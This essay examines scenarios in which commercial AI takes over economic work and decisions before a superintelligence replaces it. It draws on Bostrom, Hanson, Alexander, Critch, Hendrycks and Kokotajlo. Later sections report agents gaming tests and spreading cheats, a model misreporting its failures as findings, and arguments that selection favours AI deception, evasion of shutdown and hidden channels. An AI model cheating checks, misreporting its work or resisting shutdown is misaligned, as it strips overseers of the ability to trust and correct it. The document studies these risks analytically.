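# Scenarios in which commercial AI systems gain power first and superintelligence later replaces them

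## The two-stage sequence and where the idea comes from

Some accounts of AI catastrophe have two stages. Companies first hand much of the economy to capable but limited AI systems because doing so is profitable. A far stronger system later replaces them, and the people who agreed to the first handover may have little say in the second. Many other accounts involve only one event, in which a single system becomes far more capable than people and takes control.

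The stronger system is a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the two-stage accounts, limited systems matter because of what they do before a superintelligence exists and the position they leave everyone in when it arrives.

### The five steps

The sequence begins when firms deploy AI systems for profit. They buy these systems as they buy other machinery, to cut costs or sell more, and each purchase can be sensible on its own. In the commercial stage, AI systems that companies build and deploy for profit do a large share of economic work but are not superintelligent. This stage may start later than the first capable systems, because firms take time to buy new tools, connect them to old ones and learn what they can safely leave to them. The diffusion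 lag is the time between a capability existing and people using it widely enough to change the economy. If the lag is long and AI research is quick, the commercial stage may be very short.

As institutions hand work to AI systems, they come to depend on them. A bank that has dismissed the staff who checked its loans, for example, cannot quickly return to the old arrangement. At some level of reliance, AI systems reach partial dominance, meaning that they run much of what society depends on but people could still stop, replace or overrule them. Partial dominance is reversible by definition, though reversing it may be difficult. It ends at a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if no harm is visible yet. This point could conceivably come during the commercial stage, well before superintelligence exists.

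In the third step, firms hand over AI research itself to AI systems. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Bostrom writes that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the skilled design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He concedes that this formula is only qualitative, since there is no settled way to measure any of its terms. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the design effort, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to cancel the gain.

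The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and takeoff speed refers to how long it takes. Bostrom sorts takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). In one of his examples of a moderate takeoff, which resembles a commercial stage, cheap digital minds enter the labour market over several years, and laid-off workers protest and press governments for a guaranteed income.

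In the fourth step, a more capable AI system (the successor) arrives and replaces the one people already rely on (the incumbent). The successor may be built by the same company, a competitor, a government or the incumbent itself. An incumbent that helps build its successor faces the problem of successor alignment, which is how to make a more capable AI share its goals, much as human developers must do with AI in general. The successor, or whoever controls it, may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world if it chose to. If nobody gains such a lead, the world may stay multipolar, with several comparably powerful actors or AI systems and none in charge. Bostrom calls the opposite condition, a world with one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making, a singleton.

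In the last step, owners may switch off the first AI systems or keep them for minor work. Any of these systems that have their own goals might resist or bargain. The outcome for people depends on what the superintelligence does and whether anyone can still correct it. By then, people may have lost some of their older ways of acting without AI.

### Two rival pictures

In the first rival picture, superintelligence emerges from a laboratory into a world that AI has barely changed. This is the natural reading of Bostrom's fast takeoff. Companies have no time to reorganise around intermediate systems, and people have only the preparations they made beforehand. AI holds almost no power before superintelligence, which then gains nearly all of it. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have long disagreed about how much the economy would change before superintelligence,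 with Yudkowsky closer to the laboratory picture.

In the second rival picture, a commercial AI economy forms and nothing ever replaces it, perhaps because AI progress levels off below superintelligence or governments halt it. Such an economy could be benign. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, expects smart machines always to complement human workers, with the largest rewards going to people who are good at working with them. It could also be bad for people, if they gradually lose their income and influence to automated firms. Either way, people continue to live with the systems they learned to regulate in the early years.

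In the two-stage sequence, a society could spend years learning to supervise its commercial AI and then find that the same methods don't work on the superintelligence that replaces it. It would still have a period of warning and practice, which it would not get if superintelligence emerged directly from a laboratory.

### Bostrom's second transition

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, on multipolar outcomes, opens with a lightly regulated economy in which property rights are strong and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. Bostrom associates this kind of model above all with the economist Robin Hanson. In this scenario, machine workers that are cheaper and better than people at nearly every job push wages down to roughly the cost of running a machine. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The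 United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s.

Unlike horses, humans own capital. Owners of capital have long received around 30 per cent of world income, and in this economy their share would approach 100 per cent of a much larger total. Even people with modest savings could become rich. But machines may invest better than people, and Bostrom expects the machine-owned share of the economy to gradually approach 100 per cent unless people have completely solved the problem of controlling them. The human-owned part could still grow in absolute size as long as the machines respect property.

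In the chapter, Bostrom also gives a commercial reason for the first stage to end. When one trained worker is the template for millions of copies, a small improvement to the template is worth a great deal, and an improvement to the underlying technology is worth more. Owners would therefore spend enormous sums on research. Most of the researchers would be emulations, which are digital copies of human minds. There might be millions or even trillions of them, and some would think far faster than any brain. Bostrom considers this a good reason to expect that greatly superior artificial intelligence would soon replace human-like emulations.

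He returns to the replacement later in the chapter, when he asks how a multipolar world might become a singleton. One route is "a second transition", a further technological jump large and steep enough to give one of the remaining powers a decisive strategic advantage. His main example is a first wave of emulations whose researchers then develop self-improving AI, though he says a breakthrough in nanotechnology could have the same effect.

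Suppose two projects come through the first transition a few days apart. The gap is too small to be decisive, and both survive as major powers. Research now runs thousands or millions of times faster than when humans did it, so the leader might complete the next technology in days, hours or minutes. The same lead is then enough to win the second transition. Bostrom, who makes this argument, acknowledges that the leader gains nothing from the faster pace if espionage and imitation speed up as much as research does, because the follower then catches up sooner too.

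He also suspects that a power would be more likely to use its advantage the second time. Its decision-makers would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so they would see their options more clearly. If they were digital, they would also have less to fear from retaliation, because backups could restore even a population that had lost nine-tenths of its members.

Bostrom's emulation scenario only partly matches the two-stage sequence. He counts even the emulation wave as a form of machine superintelligence because of its speed and numbers, whereas the systems in the commercial stage fall short of superintelligence. It is also not obvious that the second transition would be more violent than the first. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on a later chapter, offers a reason for doubt. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the step from them to AI should be less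 explosive than a step directly from human society.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is entirely about the first stage. An "em" is a brain emulation, made by scanning a particular person's brain and running a model with the same connections on a computer. It has that person's habits and skills. A firm can train one em for a job and make a million copies. Wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that humans must all retire, although as a group they are rich and quickly get richer.

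Hanson expects the em economy to double in size every month or so, for two reasons. The first is historical. In a talk on the book, he put the doubling time at about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial society. Another jump of similar proportions would bring it down to about a month. The second is his engineering estimate that factories need between a few weeks and a few months to produce their own mass in new machinery. Three past eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the factory estimate leaves open whether land, energy or raw materials would limit growth. But an economy that could manufacture labour as easily as any other equipment would surely grow faster than the present one.

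By the same reasoning, the era lasts only a year or two. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed, so that period holds a millennium or more of experience. Few ems would live through much of it, because most are copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire, and the rest have useful careers of perhaps a century in subjective time. Hanson's book describes this precursor stage but not what succeeds it. He told the interviewer only that afterwards "something else may happen, I know not what".

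Some readers objected that the stage would barely exist because ordinary AI would arrive within hours of the first ems. In reply, Hanson estimated on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that at past rates of progress, conventional AI needed roughly three more centuries to reach human level. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would double about twenty times in that period. If ems appear halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. Hanson considers ten doublings enough for "a whole era" of social change.

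In a stronger version of the objection, a million excellent em researchers, each running at a million times human speed, compress three centuries of work into a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that a mind running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for such a team. He added that most innovation comes from outside formal research. Where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress has appeared closer to proportional to the square root of their number than to the number itself.

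The forecast used in this calculation has failed. AI has advanced far faster since 2016 than a timeline of several centuries allows, and no one is close to emulating a human brain. If there is a first stage, it will consist of conventional AI systems. Hanson's way of measuring the stage still works, though. How much a society changes before the successor arrives depends on how fast AI research moves relative to everything else, and a very fast economy could change more in ten months than a slow one does in decades.

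### Alexander's "Ascended Economy?"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, reviewed Hanson's book in May 2016 in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He accepted much of its economics but doubted that its workers would remain so human-like. He argued that competition would strip ems of leisure, desire and wandering thoughts until they were little different from machinery. He saw them as a stage between the present economy and one with no people in it. He took that end state from the philosopher Nick Land, though he was unsure he had read Land correctly. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, daydreaming and friendship help people work well, so competition would preserve more of human nature than Alexander feared, but he offered no assurance about the long term.

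In the comments under the review, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, took up the question Hanson had left open. After two years of ems, he wrote, someone would build a superintelligent AI from scratch, and the ems might also be replaced by something less human than themselves. He thought their speed would make safety work easier for them, but they would be competing fiercely, and some would have strange and unethical values.

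After many readers questioned the idea of an economy without people, Alexander expanded on it in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother at the end of the chain drives her child to soccer practice. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants something besides profit.

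The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each decision benefits the shareholders. Next, an algorithm-controlled venture fund becomes the owner, and the customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If the same thing happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell to one another. Mines, railways and factories multiply and the growth figures look excellent, but none of it is for anyone's benefit. Two years earlier, Bostrom had used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for something similar, a society with economic miracles but no conscious beings.

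Alexander took the automation of owners seriously because people were already attempting it. He cites the DAO, a leaderless investment fund on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that allocated money by its members' votes, and a group trying to make investment decisions with machine learning. Combining the two could create an investor with no human in it.

He then considers the objection that the whole apparatus ultimately serves human demand, and offers a closed loop of two companies as a counterexample. One company uses steel to produce mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or for a cheap supply of the other's. The two could trade indefinitely and cover the universe in steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either product. A small accident of this kind has already happened, when two pricing programs reacted to each other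 until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million.

But Alexander does not think the loop is likely. He reasons that the first companies had to sell to humans, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should trace back to some human want. Nobody wants a closed loop, so nobody would pay to build one, except by mistake. He applies the same reasoning to share ownership. Funds may own funds that own companies, but humans made the first investment and should remain the shareholders of last resort, though he puts a question mark after this claim.

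The remaining worry is drift. If a hundred layers of firms stand between a mine and a consumer, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one wants, the mine may serve nobody's purposes. A vast automated economy would also have only a few billion customers. Alexander imagines it delivering glacier water from Pluto to people who have run out of other things to buy. He considers that a good outcome while it lasts, provided governments or charities give every citizen some shares.

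Alexander is more concerned about control. Human-run companies already look for loopholes in regulation, and automated ones would have only the scruples their programmers gave them. Some might be out of reach of the law. If a government banned the ride-hailing company Uber, a programmer could release a similar service that took payment in bitcoin and paid strangers to run it on their computers, and arresting the programmer would not shut it down. As such firms became more intelligent, regulating companies would become the problem of giving a superintelligence the right goals, which he considers much harder.

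The objection about human demand is a good answer to the steel-and-robots loop, but it is much weaker against this second concern, because a company that exists entirely to enrich its human shareholders can still do great harm. Alexander gives the example of a firm that destroys South America because it was instructed to maximise shareholder value rather than to keep the shareholders alive.

Alexander does not expect his scenario, the best-known sketch of an automated commercial economy, to happen. He writes that superintelligence is probably too unstable and will "explode while still in the lab" before people have the chance to build an economy around it. Whether he is right depends on how long firms would need to automate compared with how long researchers would need to reach superintelligence, and he estimates neither.

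Alexander would change his mind if Hanson were right that AI is hard, that no intelligence explosion is near and that growth is fast, but there were no human-like ems. In that case, he thinks the world would end up with something like the ascended economy. The first couple of years would probably not be so bad. The automated corporations would then approach superintelligence, many at about the same time and in plain view, which might leave more room for research on their goals than a sudden explosion would. But by that point the most capable entities in the world would be encrypted and unregulated, and Alexander doubts that they would be in much shape to handle the transition. In this version, the corporations that already run the economy become superintelligent themselves instead of being displaced by an outside system.

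## How competition hands work and decisions to AI systems

The battery company in Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" ends up with no people in it, but a real company could stop partway, letting AI systems do the work while its managers kept making the decisions. People would then stay in charge however much of the work the systems did. The usual argument that companies would not stop there is that a rival that also hands its decisions to AI systems can act faster and charge less.

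### From single tasks to strategy

Companies tend to begin with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. An insurer, for example, might have an AI system sort its post and draft replies to customers, while a clerk reads every draft before it goes out. Later the insurer combines several tasks into one process. The system reads a claim, compares it with the policy, estimates the damage and prepares the payment, and a manager approves the result.

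Approval then becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an employee used to spend two hours on a claim and the manager spent ten minutes approving it. Checking took about 8 per cent of the labour. Once an AI system does the employee's work in a minute, the manager's ten minutes are nearly all the remaining labour and most of the delay. A better AI system saves almost no more time while a person still reads every claim, so the obvious way to save more is to check less. The manager might approve only the large claims, later a sample of one in fifty, and eventually just read a monthly summary.

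In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety expects firms to check AI output carefully at first and to stop after months or years without needing to correct anything. In his example, a company's AI has spent a year producing targeted advertisements from detailed human descriptions. The company then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign "based on past successes" and leave the rest to the system. Pursuing such an open-ended goal requires wider powers, so companies may give AI systems access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. In his scenario, AI systems eventually make the strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians make now.

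A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a manager checks 1,000 claims and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would make about 300 serious errors. Because the sample consists of ordinary claims, it may also be a poor guide to how the system would handle claims in the week after a major flood.

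### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service and each must decide whether to keep human approval of its AI system's decisions. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm works faster and takes customers from the other, so it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and they cut prices to compete, so each earns 8.

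| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps approval** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops approval** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Firm A earns more by dropping approval whatever firm B does. Its earnings rise from 10 to 14 if B keeps approval, and from 4 to 8 if B drops it. B faces the same figures, so both firms drop approval and earn 8, although both would rather have stayed at 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless or believes that the AI system has better judgement than its managers.

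The calculation changes when it includes mistakes. Let *c* be the average cost to a firm of the extra errors that human approval would have caught, including compensation, fines and lost customers. Dropping approval now earns a firm 14 − *c* instead of 10 if its rival keeps approval, and 8 − *c* instead of 4 if its rival drops it, a gain of 4 − *c* in both cases. Both firms therefore keep approval if *c* is 5, but if *c* is 3 they both still drop it and earn 5 each, half of what they would have earned if both had kept it.

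The figures are invented, so the example cannot show how often firms face such a choice. It shows that competition can lead firms to remove human approval even when they all regret the result, and that a large enough private cost would prevent this. It also leaves out customers, who may benefit when the firms' earnings fall from 10 to 8 because prices have dropped. Real firms also have choices in between, such as checking only the riskiest tenth of decisions. Firms that compete for many years may also learn to hold back together.

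The most serious omission is harm that the firm does not pay for. Suppose that dropping approval creates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident costing 10,000. The expected harm is 10, which is above the threshold of 4. But a firm worth 500 cannot lose more than 500, so its own expected loss is only 0.5 and it drops approval anyway. Because such accidents are rare, a careful firm could also go out of business before its less careful rival has one.

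### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch extended the same competitive pressure to a whole economy in a set of short stories. The first begins with technology companies selling rival "management assistant" programs, which study a company's cash flow, communications and office relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them, and companies that decline to use it fall behind.

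The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. One company develops an engineering program that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls the resulting network a production web because it can run without outside input.

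Banks are too slow for the web's companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies appear to be maximising production, but their actual goals are whatever their large, opaque networks happened to learn in training. Even their board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

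Critch then varies the scenario. In one variant, programs replace engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract automated business and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or lose importance. A much faster variant takes little more than a year and is driven mainly by automated organisations that broker deals in a digital currency. Within twelve months, their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. Most people are delighted, so governments are slow to object.

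The variants illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He concludes that correcting or shutting down a single company or AI system might not be enough, because another could take over its role. Reducing the competitive pressure might work better.

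All the variants come from one author who gave them the same ending, so their agreement is not evidence that the ending is likely. Much depends on how far human control slows a firm's growth. If two firms start at the same size, and one grows at 20 per cent a year while the other grows at 19 per cent because it spends a little on keeping people safe and supplied, the faster firm takes about 83 years to become twice as large as the slower one. If the second firm grows at only 5 per cent because it waits for people to approve every deal, this takes about five years. Looking after people may cost little in a rich automated economy, but waiting for them to decide could slow a firm's growth greatly. On these assumptions, competition is much more likely to remove people from decisions than to end all provision for them.

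### Selection for harmful traits

Hendrycks applies a similar argument to the AI systems themselves. He thinks natural selection can work outside biology, wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Companies would create variation by giving their AI agents different goals and limits. They would pass on traits by copying successful designs, and the agents that made the most money would spread furthest.

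One company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it gains an advantage when breaking the law is profitable, even if that is rare. Hendrycks argues that deceiving people, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown could help agents succeed in a similar way. He calls these traits "selfishness". Since developers could produce new AI generations in minutes, the traits might spread far faster than any biological trait. A few well-meaning developers could not prevent this if others built less considerate systems that outcompeted theirs.

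However, buyers also select among AI systems, and companies have good reasons to prefer ones that obey instructions. Breeders similarly made dogs tamer than wolves by keeping the animals they could live with. An agent willing to break the law has an advantage only if the profits exceed the expected penalties, as Hendrycks's example assumes. Most companies also buy their models from a few developers, which limits the variation that selection can act on.

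This objection is strong for faults that buyers can see. But a company that gets rid of every agent it catches lying will still keep any that lie undetected. If inspection is poor, buyers trying to choose honest agents could end up favouring skilful deceivers. Having few developers leaves less variety, but it also means that a fault in one popular model would appear in thousands of companies at once. Hendrycks's argument makes it plausible that weak checking would lead to harmful traits, but it doesn't establish that those traits will prevail where checking is good. He proposes countermeasures, including institutions that reward cooperation and limits on what AI agents may do.

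### Customers, courts and costly mistakes

In the two-firm example, anything that makes careless delegation more expensive raises *c*. Customers of a bank or a hospital will often pay for reliability and leave after a bad error. Courts can order a company to compensate people its AI system has harmed. When an agent fails, the company often has to pay someone to redo the work. Fortune (2026) reported on MIT research in which AI was more likely to fail than succeed at work that required several steps, creativity or precision. Average success rates were lower for skilled legal and IT roles than for the text-based tasks in construction and maintenance.

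Critch expects the law to be of little help. In his stories, nobody can bring a convincing case against the production web because its goods are so cheap, and American antitrust policy judges companies largely by their effect on consumers. But antitrust is only one part of the law, and low prices are no defense when a company's machinery injures someone. The more general difficulty is proving which of many automated companies caused a harm, especially one that builds up slowly across an entire economy.

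A better reply to all of these objections is that they weaken as AI improves. Companies have a reason to keep people in charge of an unreliable agent only until someone builds a reliable one. They could then face pressure to remove people instead. If an AI system made fewer mistakes than the managers who approve its decisions, customers might prefer the firm that had removed its managers, and a court might ask why a company had let a tired employee overrule the more accurate system. How long the objections hold therefore depends partly on how well AI systems do real work.

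### Wide use and actual transfer

A company can use AI in every department and still have people make every decision. It hands over a decision when it lets an AI system make a payment, sign a contract or dismiss an employee without a person's approval. The system is also effectively deciding when a person must approve its recommendations but never refuses one. A manager who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute to consider each.

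The most common statistics measure only how many people use AI. Portfolio's *Kudarcot vallanak az irodai munkát előnyben részesítő cégek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business press, reports that 74 per cent of workers worldwide use some kind of AI assistant in their job, up from 64 per cent in 2025. That figure counts an employee who asks an assistant to tidy up an email the same as one who lets it choose a supplier, so it doesn't show how much decision-making workers delegate. Portfolio also describes companies that cut junior posts over the previous year and a half and are now hiring beginners again because experienced staff are hard to find, so some delegation is evidently reversible at this stage.

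Tests of AI on real work come closer to showing what an employer would need to know before delegating work to it. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

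A hurried manager could miss some of these errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that AI generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

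A second round followed in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a bad sign for any company hoping to replace its human checkers with AI.

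Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, so the percentages may not apply to an insurer or a shipping company. It is more telling that Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and that its staff now partly automate that step in their own work. A model that scores 65 per cent saves limited labour, since a person must still find and fix the mistakes. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, there is no reason to check each chart. A task may therefore change little for years and then be handed over quickly.

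The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects where the AI does at least as well. According to The Decoder's report on the July 2026 results, the best score rose from 2.5 per cent to 16.1 per cent in eight months. Scale Labs runs the index jointly with Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, whose own account is *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system still fell short on five projects in six, but after such a rapid rise, few employers would base a long-term plan on the score staying at that level.

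These tests cover work that someone else has already defined. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes a much more open task in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. In November 2026, he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invite bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and drew up a marketing plan and prices.

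Mollick handed the AI system strategic decisions as well as work, since it chose the product, the market and the price. Under his terms, the human owner would contribute four hours a year. But launching a business is a much easier test than running one for a year, when customers, competitors and mistakes all affect the result. Mollick also had little to lose, while an established company that handed over the same choices would risk its existing customers and its reputation.

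### When automated checks replace people

A company that removes human approval will usually replace it with an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments on how many AI agents working together may respond to such checks. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing that test, or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

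Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that labelled each teammate's code as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. No one had retrained the models or changed the rule against cheating. A company that tested such an agent alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team, and therefore underestimate *c*.

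Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be correct. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, since they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. The record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. In one set of teams with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

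The results varied widely between models and settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid mentions other researchers who found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The headline total of 20,111 agents also seems to count some of them more than once, since Vaid lists 1,224 for the main team experiment, exactly three times the 408 that worked in its first round.

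In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software developer Mawer (2026) tried something similar in an ordinary code project and got a different result. Mawer planted an approved cheat and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, which fits Vaid's finding for Claude, but it never removed the cheat either. An agent like this would not spread a bad practice, but a company couldn't count on it to remove one.

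Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that researchers at Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical problems and share their results. One agent found that it could cheat by redefining the symbols in a problem to make the proof trivial. The checking program accepted these false proofs and added them to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. But some agents, without being told to, examined the suspicious proofs, warned the others, filed complaints and suggested repairs.

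The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents open channels that people can monitor and penalizing repeated violations more heavily. They argue that agents without permitted channels will set up hidden ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. A company that followed this advice would catch more of its agents' mistakes, but it would also need people with the time and knowledge to judge the complaints. That would bring back part of the cost it had hoped to save by dropping human approval.

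## How much power the first systems gain, and whether it can be taken back

People may say that AI "dominates" an industry when most firms buy it, those firms could not operate without it, or it makes decisions that nobody reviews. These situations differ in who holds the power and how hard it would be to take back.

### Five kinds of power

Suppose most hospitals in a country use one developer's AI model to assign beds, order drugs and advise doctors. The developer can probably raise its prices. But if a rival model works just as well, a hospital can switch within weeks, so the developer has little power over it.

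Operational dependence on a system is how much disruption would follow if it stopped, which doesn't always match its market share. Nearly every office uses a spellchecker but could manage without one. A single program that settles payments between banks has a tiny share of the software market, but its failure could halt a country's commerce. Whoever can stop the service holds the power, and that is usually the developer, the owner of the data centre or the state. The AI system itself has this power only if it can refuse to work and prevent people from replacing it.

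Influence over decisions is the kind of power an AI system is most likely to hold itself. If doctors accept nearly all of its advice, any bias it acquired in training shapes how they treat patients, whether or not anyone intended it. This influence is easy to end once people distrust the advice, but finding out that they should distrust it takes much more work, because someone has to check the advice independently.

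Legal ownership still belongs to people and their companies, and force belongs mainly to states. Both depend on human cooperation, since courts have to enforce property rights and soldiers have to follow orders. A government that automated its army would also depend on AI systems to use force, the one kind of power that could otherwise settle a dispute over the other kinds.

| Kind of power | Usual holder | Cost of taking it back | What it lacks compared with a decisive strategic advantage |
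|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Developer | Switching costs, if a good rival exists | Customers can leave and regulators can intervene |
| Operational dependence | Whoever can stop the service | Lost output until people or another system take over | Its holder can disrupt a society without being able to govern it |
| Influence over decisions | AI system, and whoever trains it | Independent experts with time to check | People can ignore the advice |
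| Legal ownership | Shareholders and founders | Compensation, lawsuits or new taxes | Owners need courts and police |
| Force | State | Possibly a coup or a war | Other states have forces too |

None of these amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, but an AI system could do enormous harm with much less power. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, on the scale of ten million deaths or more. A system that ran a continent's power grid might have that advantage without being able to rule anyone. Operational dependence on a commercial system could therefore make it dangerous even if it were far from superintelligent, provided that it had some reason to cause harm and people could not restore the grid quickly.

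### A point of no return before the economy changes

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) thinks people will probably lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before world economic growth visibly accelerates. He calls the time when this happens the point of no return, and expects it to be a period rather than a single day.

He argues that more capable AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but that the two may need different capabilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories. A political faction, however, might gladly pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI strategist. Instead of seizing a government, an unsafe AI system might only need to persuade officials that the people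 warning about it were too cautious, which many respected humans would already be saying.

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent for power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850. Much of the conquest came later, which weakens the example. Britain took most of India after 1757, and European states took most of Africa after 1880, when they had industrial weapons and transport. The example does show that people with a modest advantage can gain a great deal of power over others before that advantage raises world output.

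Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expects developers to release AI products so quickly that the economy will speed up months or years before much better versions exist. Kokotajlo agrees that either could come first. His argument is strongest for influence over decisions, because a few well-placed users can hand that influence to AI systems without affecting economic growth figures.

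### Why institutions serve people

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI systems did all this better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less leverage when they complained.

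In the economic version, people can buy things because employers need their work and pay them for it. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

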